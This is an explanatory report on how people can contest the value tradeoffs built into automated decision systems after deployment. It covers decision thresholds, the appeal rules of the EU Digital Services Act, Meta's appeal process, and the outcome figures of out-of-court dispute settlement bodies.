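# Channels for contesting an AI system's value tradeoffs after deployment

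## What a value tradeoff is and what it means to contest one

A value tradeoff is a choice, built into a system, about which of two competing harms or goods counts for more. Companies and public bodies use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs off. Social media platforms run classifiers that take posts down, lenders score applicants, benefit agencies flag claims as possible fraud, and general-purpose AI models answer or refuse users' questions. All of these systems make opposite kinds of mistakes. A moderation system can remove a harmless post or leave an abusive one up, and a fraud detector can accuse an honest claimant or miss a dishonest one. The deployer, meaning the company or public body that uses the system, can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless it gets a better model or better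 data. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of each kind is acceptable.

Contestation means challenging a decision, a rule or a system as wrong or unjustified and asking for a change. The channels for it include a platform's own appeals process, independent review bodies, a legal right to human review, ombudspersons and the courts. A person can use one of these successfully and get her post or her benefits back, yet leave the system unchanged. The reason has to do with where in the system the tradeoff is made.

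### How a threshold weighs two harms

Take a classifier that gives each post a probability p of breaking the platform's rules. Suppose the probabilities are accurate, in the sense that of all the posts scoring 0.7, about 70 percent really do break the rules. The score alone does not settle what the platform should do. For that the platform also needs a view of the costs. Write c_missed for the harm of leaving up a post that breaks the rules, and c_wrongful for the harm of removing one that does not. Leaving the post up carries an expected harm of p × c_missed, and removing it carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × c_wrongful. Removal is the less harmful option when

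p × c_missed > (1 − p) × c_wrongful

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (c_wrongful + c_missed) > c_wrongful, and so the platform should remove when

p > c_wrongful / (c_wrongful + c_missed)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed piece of abuse, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. When a thousand posts all score 0.7, the platform removes all of them at a threshold of 0.5, including about 300 that broke no rule. At 0.8 it leaves them all up, including about 700 that broke one. The classifier and the posts are the same in both cases, and only the relative weight given to the two errors differs.

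The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a threshold t, which is t/(1 − t). A platform that removes posts only above a threshold of 0.9 therefore behaves as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone at the company has stated that ratio. Philosophers of science call the acceptance of such errors inductive risk. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, apply the idea to automated decisions and conclude that setting the threshold is ultimately an ethical decision that the decision maker cannot leave to the data.

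Suppose the platform has chosen a cut-off of 0.5, and 60 of the 300 authors who lost a harmless post complain. A reviewer reads each of the 60 posts, agrees that it was harmless and restores it. The next harmless post to score 0.7 will still come down, because the reversals didn't change the costs or the cut-off. Staff could use the reversals to retrain the model or reconsider the costs, but this doesn't happen automatically.

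### What a person can contest, and what can come of it

A user whose post has been removed can make several different complaints. She can object to the outcome in her own case, arguing that the platform misjudged a harmless post. She can object to the rule or the threshold, arguing, for example, that the platform removes too many harmless posts in order to catch abuse. Or she can object to the use of the system at all, arguing that software should not remove this kind of speech, however well it is tuned.

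Freiesleben and colleagues make similar distinctions using the example of a student flagged for cheating by her school's software. The student may say that she did not cheat, that the school's threshold produces too many false accusations, or that using generative AI in an exam should not count as an offence. Only the first complaint is a dispute about facts within the school's standards. The other two are objections to the standards themselves, and a teacher who rereads one exam script has neither the information nor, usually, the authority to deal with them.

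What comes of a challenge varies too, and a scale of four steps is enough to describe it:

1. Recorded only. The organisation logs or publishes the complaint, and nothing else changes.
2. Case corrected. One person's decision is reversed while the system stays as it was.
3. System changed. The deployer alters the threshold, the rule, the model or the use of the system, so that later decisions about other people differ.
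4. System withdrawn. The deployer stops using it.

The effect of a challenge may be broader or narrower than its target. A complaint about one post may reveal a fault that leads the platform to change its threshold. A lawsuit against a whole system may end with a payment to the claimant and the software still running.

### Contestation, recourse and explanation

Much of the technical work that promises to help people facing automated decisions concerns explanation, which means telling a person why the system decided as it did, rather than contestation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision, but she cannot verify the score, try out alternatives or produce evidence against it. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation and the information flows one way, whereas a person contesting a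 decision has to be able to direct the inquiry herself.

Another large part concerns recourse, meaning what a person can change about herself to get a different result from the same system. A rejected job applicant may learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues define recourse as accepting the decision as valid and looking for a way to a better one, while contestation starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They also argue that recourse presupposes cooperation, whereas contestation makes the parties adversaries, since the deployer may lose trust or face liability if the person finds an error. For the author of a removed post, recourse would be advice to leave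 out a certain word next time, which is little use if her complaint is that the word was harmless.

The same kind of explanation often has to serve both recourse and contestation. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have changed if some input had been different. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher. Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce and understand, and they have become the standard tool for recourse. Huang and Grote are mostly pessimistic about their use for contestation.

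Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and only some help a person contest it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a lawsuit over hiring software that used personality tests. It may be true both that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result and that he would have got one with more work experience. Only the statement about the test helps him contest the decision, and an employer free to choose would have every reason to give him the one about experience. Features useful for contesting also tend to be ones a person cannot change, such as race or age, so no recourse tool would mention them. Checking these features one at a time is not enough, because a model might reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Combinations must be tested too, and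 their number grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.

The method misses other errors almost entirely. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio, whereas showing her the record would reveal it immediately.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the domain and the law. They limit the number because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. They also distinguish between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and the stronger evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Their account requires only the weaker standard, so a counterfactual can be useful for getting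 a decision reviewed even if it isn't enough to overturn it.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact the deployer cares about, such as whether a student cheated or a borrower would have defaulted. It is epistemically correct if it is what the person's true features warrant, given the true probabilities and the deployer's chosen threshold. An epistemically correct decision can still be normatively incorrect. Even if a lender correctly estimates that each borrower in a group has a 0.9 probability of defaulting, about one in ten of them would repay.

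They then show that common explanation methods prove rather little in either sense. A counterfactual might show that someone almost identical to you got the loan. If similar people should get similar decisions, the system has made a mistake, but it may have made it in the other person's case. Sometimes the difference is legitimate, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18. LIME fits a simple linear model around one person's data to estimate which way each feature pushes the score. It may show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That looks absurd and may well point to a fault in the model, but the fault may be in how it treats similar cases rather than this one, and most models have such faults. The same is true of Anchors, which look for a small set of conditions that almost determine the outcome.

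Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence that do better, one of which is predictive multiplicity. If a developer retrained the model with equally defensible settings, the new model would be about as accurate but would produce different decisions for some individuals. Suppose that of 100 such models, 60 reject an applicant and 40 accept her. Whatever the right decision is, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. The deployer can rebut this only by giving a reason to prefer the model it used.

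Incorrect feature values are simpler to contest. If the bank's data about an applicant is wrong and its model would have approved her on the corrected data, the bank can still refuse her only if it doubts its own model. To discover the error and its effect, she needs to see her data and try the model on other inputs.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which concerns facts the system never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, can bring dated drafts or a version history. Such evidence should be admitted, the argument goes, because decisions based on more of the relevant evidence are better on average. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a theorem about the number of wrong decisions, but the number is sure to behave that way only when both kinds of error weigh the same. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.8, and 100 posts score 0.81. It removes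 them all, 19 of them wrongly. Further evidence then splits them into 50 posts at 0.79, which now stay up, and 50 at 0.83, which are still removed. Errors rise from 19 to 48. But if a wrongful removal counts as four units of harm and a violating post left up counts as one, total harm falls from 76 to 73.5. Better evidence reduces harm as the deployer weighs it, but a person who weighs the errors differently may see no improvement.

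All of this evidence takes the threshold as given. Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly set aside challenges to the deployer's ethical standards, so a person may have every document they recommend and still have no basis for objecting to a threshold of 0.5. Arguing about the threshold requires figures for the whole population, such as how many errors of each kind the system makes and whom they affect, and a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Huang and Grote treat such questions separately from contestation, as part of justification, which covers the use of a model as a whole. In justification, developers and deployers bear the burden of proof and experts do the checking, whereas in contestation, as they define it, the person has to find the error.

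A challenge also needs more than evidence. Stewart lists five ways in which contestation fails: the person gets no reason; she gets a reason but no evidence to test it with; she has evidence but nowhere to take it; the forum has no clear standard for success; or she wins and nothing is put right. To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the resolved cases, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. All six cases against platforms failed despite full access to evidence, because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability.

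The gap is striking but supports only weak conclusions. Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access whenever the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the access measure partly reflects how strong the case already was. "Success" also includes any settlement of $50,000 or more, so a payment to one person counts the same as an order to stop using the software.

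### The case for an individual right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should have a legal right to challenge such decisions one by one. American proposals at the time concentrated on systemic governance, meaning duties to assess and audit a system, mostly before anyone uses it. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that a person is owed a fair procedure before an authority takes something important from them. They thought such a right would fit a long American tradition and would not be a European import. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their proposed right as one that protects fairness and consistency as well as procedure, and that requires meaningful notice, an explanation, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct the result.

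Laws can grant such a right in different forms, and Kaminski and Urban sort them along two axes. A contestation rule spells out the details in advance, including notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint. A contestation standard announces that people may contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. On the other axis, a procedural right concerns only the process, while a substantive right also supplies the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. The combinations make four models, which for a removed post would look roughly like this:

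| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Contestation rule | The law fixes notice, deadlines and the form of the complaint, but not what makes a removal wrong. | The law fixes the steps and also the grounds on which the author wins. |
| Contestation standard | The law grants a right to contest, and the platform or a regulator works out the steps. | The law names the grounds and leaves the steps open. |

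Kaminski and Urban illustrate the models with existing schemes, including the US procedure for disputing credit card charges and the right to contest solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR states this right in a few words, with little detail on how to exercise it.

Whether the right to contest is procedural or substantive affects whether the author can challenge a value tradeoff. A procedural right gets her a hearing, but she can win only on grounds the platform already recognises, and a platform is unlikely to recognise "your threshold is too low" as one of them. A substantive right could let her challenge the threshold if the law made an excessive rate of wrongful removals a ground of complaint, but not if all the grounds it listed concerned the single post.

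### What individual challenges miss, and the reply

The main objection to a right of this kind is that it puts the work on the person harmed and leaves the fault in the system uncorrected. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* illustrates this with school grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past data. Suppose such a model favours wealthy schools. Families with money and confidence will appeal more often than others, including when the model was right, and some may persuade a reviewer to raise a correct grade. Nobody appeals a grade that is too high. The appeals could therefore leave the overall distribution of grades less fair than the model made it.

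That last point applies to any system with two kinds of error. An author whose harmless post is removed has a decision to appeal, but the target of an abusive post that stays up often has none, unless the platform also takes complaints from people who report posts. If only one side can use a channel, the deployer receives complaints about only one kind of error, and even a deployer who learned from every appeal would move the threshold in only one direction.

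The problem grows with scale. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system algorithmically flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent. By Psyche's account, roughly 85 percent of the flags were false, or about 34,000 wrong accusations. If one in five of the wrongly accused had appealed and every appeal had succeeded, more than 27,000 false accusations would still have stood. Psyche instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated instrument, which auditors or an ombudsman would enforce by examining the whole system's performance and how its errors are distributed. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) makes a parallel argument about platforms, that the decisions that matter most are made before any individual case arises and regulation built on correcting single errors does not reach them.

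Kaminski and Urban's main reply is that they propose the individual right "in addition" to audits, not as a substitute, so the faults that appeals miss are no reason to refuse people an appeal. An audit that lowers next year's error rate does nothing for the claimant accused of fraud this year. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that constitutional due process often requires that people be able to contest government decisions about them. They also counter the objection that appeals miss faults, noting that challenges to single decisions can be a valuable way to discover systemic errors.

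How far that last claim holds depends on the fault. With 85 percent of flags wrong, even a small, skewed set of successful appeals should have alarmed anyone who counted them. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, mostly about people who never appeal, could run for years without such a sign. In both cases, someone has to count the successful appeals and report the result to whoever controls the threshold. Contestation procedures, as usually described, don't include these steps. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* presents one by Lyons and colleagues that starts with the decision, moves through notice, explanation and complaint, and ends with a review of that same decision.

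Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) accept in *Contestable AI by Design* that appeals can shift burdens onto individuals and handle decisions one at a time. They collect remedies from the literature. These are representatives who act for the person, collective complaints, and published appeals that let people compare their treatment and find others in the same position. The five system features in their framework are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. The six practices for the organisation are safeguards before development, open argument with affected people over how to model them, quality assurance during development, quality assurance after deployment, training and other measures to reduce risk, and third-party oversight.

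Two of the practices apply directly to the threshold. Debate with affected people during development would expose the competing values before anyone set it. Quality assurance after deployment would treat appeals and corrections as feedback on the whole decision process, a step missing from the example of the 60 restored posts. But Alfrink and colleagues drew the framework from a small set of academic papers, many of which tested no intervention, and they present it as ready for trial. The framework describes what a deployer would have to build, but does not show whether deployers who build it then change their systems.

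## Appeals to the platform that made the decision

In an internal appeal, the organisation that made a decision also rules on the complaint about it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets the rules for these appeals on all but the smallest online platforms. The procedure has four steps: a statement of reasons, a complaint, a review and a reply.

### From removal to reply

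Suppose a platform takes down the harmless post from the earlier example, the one that scored 0.7. Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to tell the author what it has restricted, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means to detect the post or make the decision, and how she can challenge the result. The platform must also name the law or the clause in its own terms that the post allegedly broke, and explain why. Platforms took 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Article 17 does not require the platform to disclose the post's score, the threshold or the classifier's error rate, so the author won't learn them.

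Many users get less explanation than Article 17 requires. GFF, a German civil liberties organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a statement of reasons must fit the specific case and identify the aspect of the content in dispute. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, often tells suspended users that they broke a guideline without saying which one. Meta told her that it gives reasons as the DSA requires. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about accounts and services restricted without adequate reasons.

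The author then has at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. This right comes from Article 20, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full. The right covers removals, reduced visibility, suspended accounts and lost earnings, and the platform must make it easy to submit a precise and substantiated complaint. People who notified the platform of an illegal post can also complain if it stays up, which partly answers the objection that only one side of the tradeoff gets an appeal. But people who reported only a breach of the platform's terms do not have this right.

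The platform must reverse its decision if, on reviewing the complaint, it finds sufficient grounds to think that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, or that the user's conduct did not warrant the penalty. Under Kaminski and Urban's scheme, this counts as a fairly detailed procedure with some substantive grounds, but the platform itself wrote most of the rules those grounds refer to. The user can win by showing that her post was harmless under the rule, but not by showing that the threshold is too low.

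The platform then has to send her a reasoned decision without undue delay, though Article 20 sets no deadline in days. The platform must also tell her where she can go next, including to an independent dispute settlement body. If her appeal succeeds, the platform must reverse the decision, but the article does not require it to look for other posts that its classifier misjudged in the same way.

### What a 30 percent reversal rate reveals

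In February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the two years since the DSA began to apply. Platforms had reversed 30 percent of those decisions, or almost 50 million. The Commission did not list the platforms included in the total, so one or two large companies may account for much of it.

Fifty million reversals is a large number of corrected cases, and it suggests a rough minimum for the number of decisions that were wrong by the platforms' own standards, although a platform may sometimes reverse a sound decision by mistake. The 30 percent is an overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer finds wrong. Because users choose which decisions to appeal, this rate can differ from the share of all decisions that were wrong. In the earlier example of the 60 restored posts, the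 overturn rate was 100 percent, though only 30 percent of the removals were wrong.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two rates can be. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and suppose people are k times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a right one. If reviewers always judge correctly, the overturn rate R is

R = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = R / (R + k(1 − R))

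An overturn rate of 30 percent is then compatible with very different systems:

| How much likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision (k) | Share of all decisions that are wrong (e) |
|---|---|
| half as likely | 46% |
| equally likely | 30% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 10 times | 4% |

People who know they did nothing wrong probably appeal more readily, which makes the lower figures more likely. But some of them will give up because they can't work out what they supposedly did, and experienced spammers may appeal every removal. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they uphold half of the wrong decisions that reach them and never reverse a right one, an overturn rate of 30 percent means that 60 percent of the appealed decisions were wrong.

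A change in the reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. A platform that raises its threshold for removing posts will remove fewer doubtful ones, receive fewer good appeals and probably reverse a smaller share of the removals that users appeal. But that share would also fall if the platform kept the same threshold and let the software that removed the posts judge the appeals.

The Commission's total covers decisions affecting users' own content or accounts, so it provides little information about appeals over abuse that a platform left up. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, examines those appeals in *Rights without reach* (2025). It reported 301 items it considered criminal to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025, and filed 134 internal complaints. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026),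 a written question from a member of the European Parliament, gives the results. Internal complaints succeeded in 24 percent of cases in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, the platforms had removed only 57 percent of the reported content. The sample is small and relies on HateAid's own legal assessments, so a different mix of cases could explain some of the fall. The results still give reason to doubt that people complaining about missed abuse also have a 30 percent chance of success.

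### Who or what reads the complaint

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the review uses a different judge or new evidence. If the platform runs the same classifier on the same post, the score will be the same and the removal will stand.

Article 20 requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It does not expressly require a person to read each complaint. A strict reading would still have someone consider every case, while under a looser one a model could draft or propose most decisions, with staff checking samples and stepping in when something looks wrong. Arimont asked the Commission in January 2026 how it reviews and enforces the ban on solely automated decisions.

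The difference between these readings matters because Meta plans to automate more of its content enforcement. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on more of this work over the next few years, while people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states more firmly that people make the final decision on those appeals. Neither document promises the same for an appeal about a single post. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June Meta had moved roughly half of its review requests from people to language models, and that it aimed to automate at least 90 percent of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year. Wallace gives no separate figure for appeals.

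Meta defends the change by saying that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations (statement quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If so, they may well reduce both kinds of error on first review. But appeals are a harder test, because they tend to contain more of the posts that a model has already misjudged. According to Harrison Dupré, employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a bad decision fixed.

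Users describe appeals that no person seems to review. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, told Ströbele Romero that he clicked the link to appeal his suspension and read that Meta was checking his documents, although he had submitted none. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform in Hamburg, bought a subscription solely to reach a human employee, but the employee she reached couldn't help, and Meta later disabled the account permanently. The Next Web (2026) describes a business owner who learned after a week that her appeal had failed and that she could not request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

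None of these accounts proves that software alone decided an appeal. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, and the company did not answer.

Meta can provide human review quickly when it has to. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally or pay a daily fine. Wallace reports that the measures Meta then listed included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. This change of procedure covered only two presidential campaigns and came from a court order rather than the ordinary appeals process.

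### Meta's new appeal form

New evidence is the other way for a review to reach a different result, but Meta's appeal forms appear to have given users in the EU little chance to supply any. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that the appeal systems did not appear to let people say why they disagreed or attach supporting evidence. The owner of a blocked Facebook page could not, for example, send a document showing that the page was hers.

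On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and will let them attach up to three files. It will also make the tool for reporting illegal content accessible within two clicks, where users previously needed between 11 and 20. Meta has four months to comply, until the end of March 2027, and the Commission will monitor the result, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

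A user whose post was removed for quoting a slur in order to criticise it can now explain this in the new form and attach the source. This is the kind of overruling evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, and a reviewer who reads it may restore a post that the classifier would have removed a second time. But the commitments on appeals concern how users submit a complaint. They do not require Meta to change the classifier, its threshold or the rule it enforces, so the next user who does the same may also have the post removed. The form should improve case correction, but it would lead to system change only if Meta used what people write in it to find and fix recurring mistakes, which the published commitments do not require.

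Critics doubt that the form will fix even individual cases. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that wrongful account bans remain a large problem and that Meta apparently automates complaint handling as well as moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, says the group documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the files users attach and what part automation will play, and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. If a model processes the text box, the evidence may still help, but the user cannot know whether anyone considered it.

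The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case is not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it may open new proceedings. It currently has no proceedings open against Meta on content moderation or complaint channels. Its remaining investigations under the same proceedings concern deceptive advertising and disinformation, the visibility of political content, and tools for monitoring elections.

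### Experiments on appeal design

In an early online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, gave participants different ways to appeal an automated moderation decision and compared them with a group that had no appeal. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decision as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal.

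The participants' written responses help explain why. Some disputed the decision, but others objected to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post or uphold its removal cannot address most of these objections. Meta's new text box will presumably attract the same ones.

A later study suggests that the kind of review matters more than whether one exists. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a prompt answer, and they judged human review with participation to be the fairest. The two results are compatible, since people can prefer one appeal process to another and still distrust the system behind both.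 Neither study tested whether a better appeal leads to more accurate decisions.

### Changes that platforms attribute to appeals

A platform is well placed to learn from its own appeals, because it has the reversed decisions and controls the classifier. There is little public evidence that platforms do this. In its description of its AI enforcement, Meta says it continuously evaluates each model after deployment and can adjust it if problems arise. Meta does not mention basing those adjustments on decisions reversed on appeal, and it gives no example of a rule or model that it changed because of them.

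Early in 2025, Meta announced that it wanted to allow more content. It later reported good results from changes that reduced mistakes and focused its proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations. These changes alter the value tradeoff, because searching for fewer kinds of violation generally means missing more of the lesser ones in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. Changing the system in this way affects far more people than any single appeal. Complaints may have contributed to the decision, but Meta did not give them as a reason.

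A platform could document the link between reversals and changes to its classifier without much difficulty. It could publish its reversals for each rule, state which threshold or wording it changed in response, and compare a random sample of removals from before and after the change. The DSA already requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but those totals do not show whether a platform used the reversals to correct its classifier.

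## Independent bodies that review platform decisions

A user who loses an internal appeal can take the dispute outside the platform. In the EU, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets her choose a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platform decisions. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of them. Meta also has an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which rules on selected cases and recommends policy changes.

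### How a dispute runs

Suppose the user whose harmless post was removed goes to Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. She fills in a form, free of charge, and staff check whether the dispute is eligible. They turn away disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or illegal content, and forms that give too little information. They then ask the platform for the post. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the removal followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions, and tell both sides whether they uphold or overturn it. The platform doesn't have to comply, although the DSA requires it to engage with the body in good faith. Decisions took 65 days on average, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

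If the platform has sent none of the material needed for a review after 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision for the user. Reviewers can still judge a post that is online by following the user's link, but if the platform has removed the post, only the platform can show it to them.

As in an internal appeal, she can't win by objecting to the rule or the threshold. The Centre rules on individual disputes and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. Although independent of the platform, it decides disputes within the value tradeoff the platform has chosen.

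### Reviewed cases and default decisions

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, an overturn rate of 59 percent. Including default decisions would raise the share of wins for users to 88 percent, but a default shows only that the platform didn't send what reviewers needed, and some of those users probably did break the rules. Dividing the 1,714 by all decisions gives 17 percent, which is also misleading because it counts every unexamined case as one the platform got right.

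The figures for User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, show a similar gap. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those where it examined the substance. Some of the co-authors work for User Rights.

Even the 59 percent combines very different disputes:

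| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's post that the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removal of the user's own post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

About half of all the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre overturned 70 percent of those decisions. Without these cases, its overall overturn rate would be 48 percent. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three civil society organisations that work on hate speech, so the overall rate depends heavily on who submits disputes and can't serve as an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

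The reviewed cases also lean towards removal. According to the Centre's breakdown, its reviewers told platforms to take down about 1,350 posts and restore about 300. The main reason is probably that posts still online are easier to review, since anyone can see them. A platform that adjusted its classifier to fit these rulings alone would remove more posts, even if it wrongly removed posts as often as it wrongly left them up.

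### Why platforms withhold the content

Account suspensions are the largest group of eligible disputes, and the Centre can review almost none of them. Of the more than 5,000 that users submitted, over 4,600 concerned Facebook or Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of these. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but they sometimes reply that they can't find it or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile.

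Platforms also argue that Article 21 does not cover many of these disputes. It covers decisions a platform takes because information supplied by the user is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. In refusal letters reproduced in ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), platforms say they acted on the user's behaviour instead, so there is nothing to review. The ODS Network, an association of the dispute settlement bodies, accepts this argument for someone who spreads malware or runs many accounts to inflate engagement figures. It rejects the argument where a platform suspends someone for repeated violations, because each strike against the account came from a particular post. The network's reading seems better, though it also brings the bodies more cases.

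Another argument is about whether restrictions that have ended can still be reviewed. In one of the Network's examples, a user posted about a candidate's merits on 25 November, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it two days after the vote. When the user later filed a dispute, the platform refused to take part because the restriction no longer applied. If the platform is right, it can avoid review by keeping its penalties short. The Network adds that a strike may stay on the account after the penalty ends, and that users may avoid the subject in future.

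Platforms and review bodies also disagree about data protection. A reviewer judging a comment may need to see the thread around it and the video it replies to, but platforms doubt that the GDPR lets them share other people's material. The bodies argue that the duty to cooperate in good faith provides the legal basis for sharing it.

Platforms including Google, Meta and TikTok have also warned, through their industry group, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, of inconsistent decisions, abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). They object that the bodies lack common standards of expertise and transparent fees. Some of these complaints are hard to dismiss, because a user may choose any certified body that covers her dispute, and two bodies may judge the same post differently.

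### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

A ruling against the platform corrects a case only if the platform acts on it, and Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't know whether that has happened. In one case described in its report, Facebook restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. The picture was a nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. In another, TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. The Centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three civil society organisations, 68 percent of them against the platform, but it knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented.

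User Rights routinely asks platforms for this information, so it can compare them. In 64.9 percent of its cases, the platform treated the content as User Rights had recommended. The figure was close to 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta. These rates include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta. The mix of cases may differ between companies, but a gap this wide suggests that the result of a non-binding ruling depends largely on which platform receives it.

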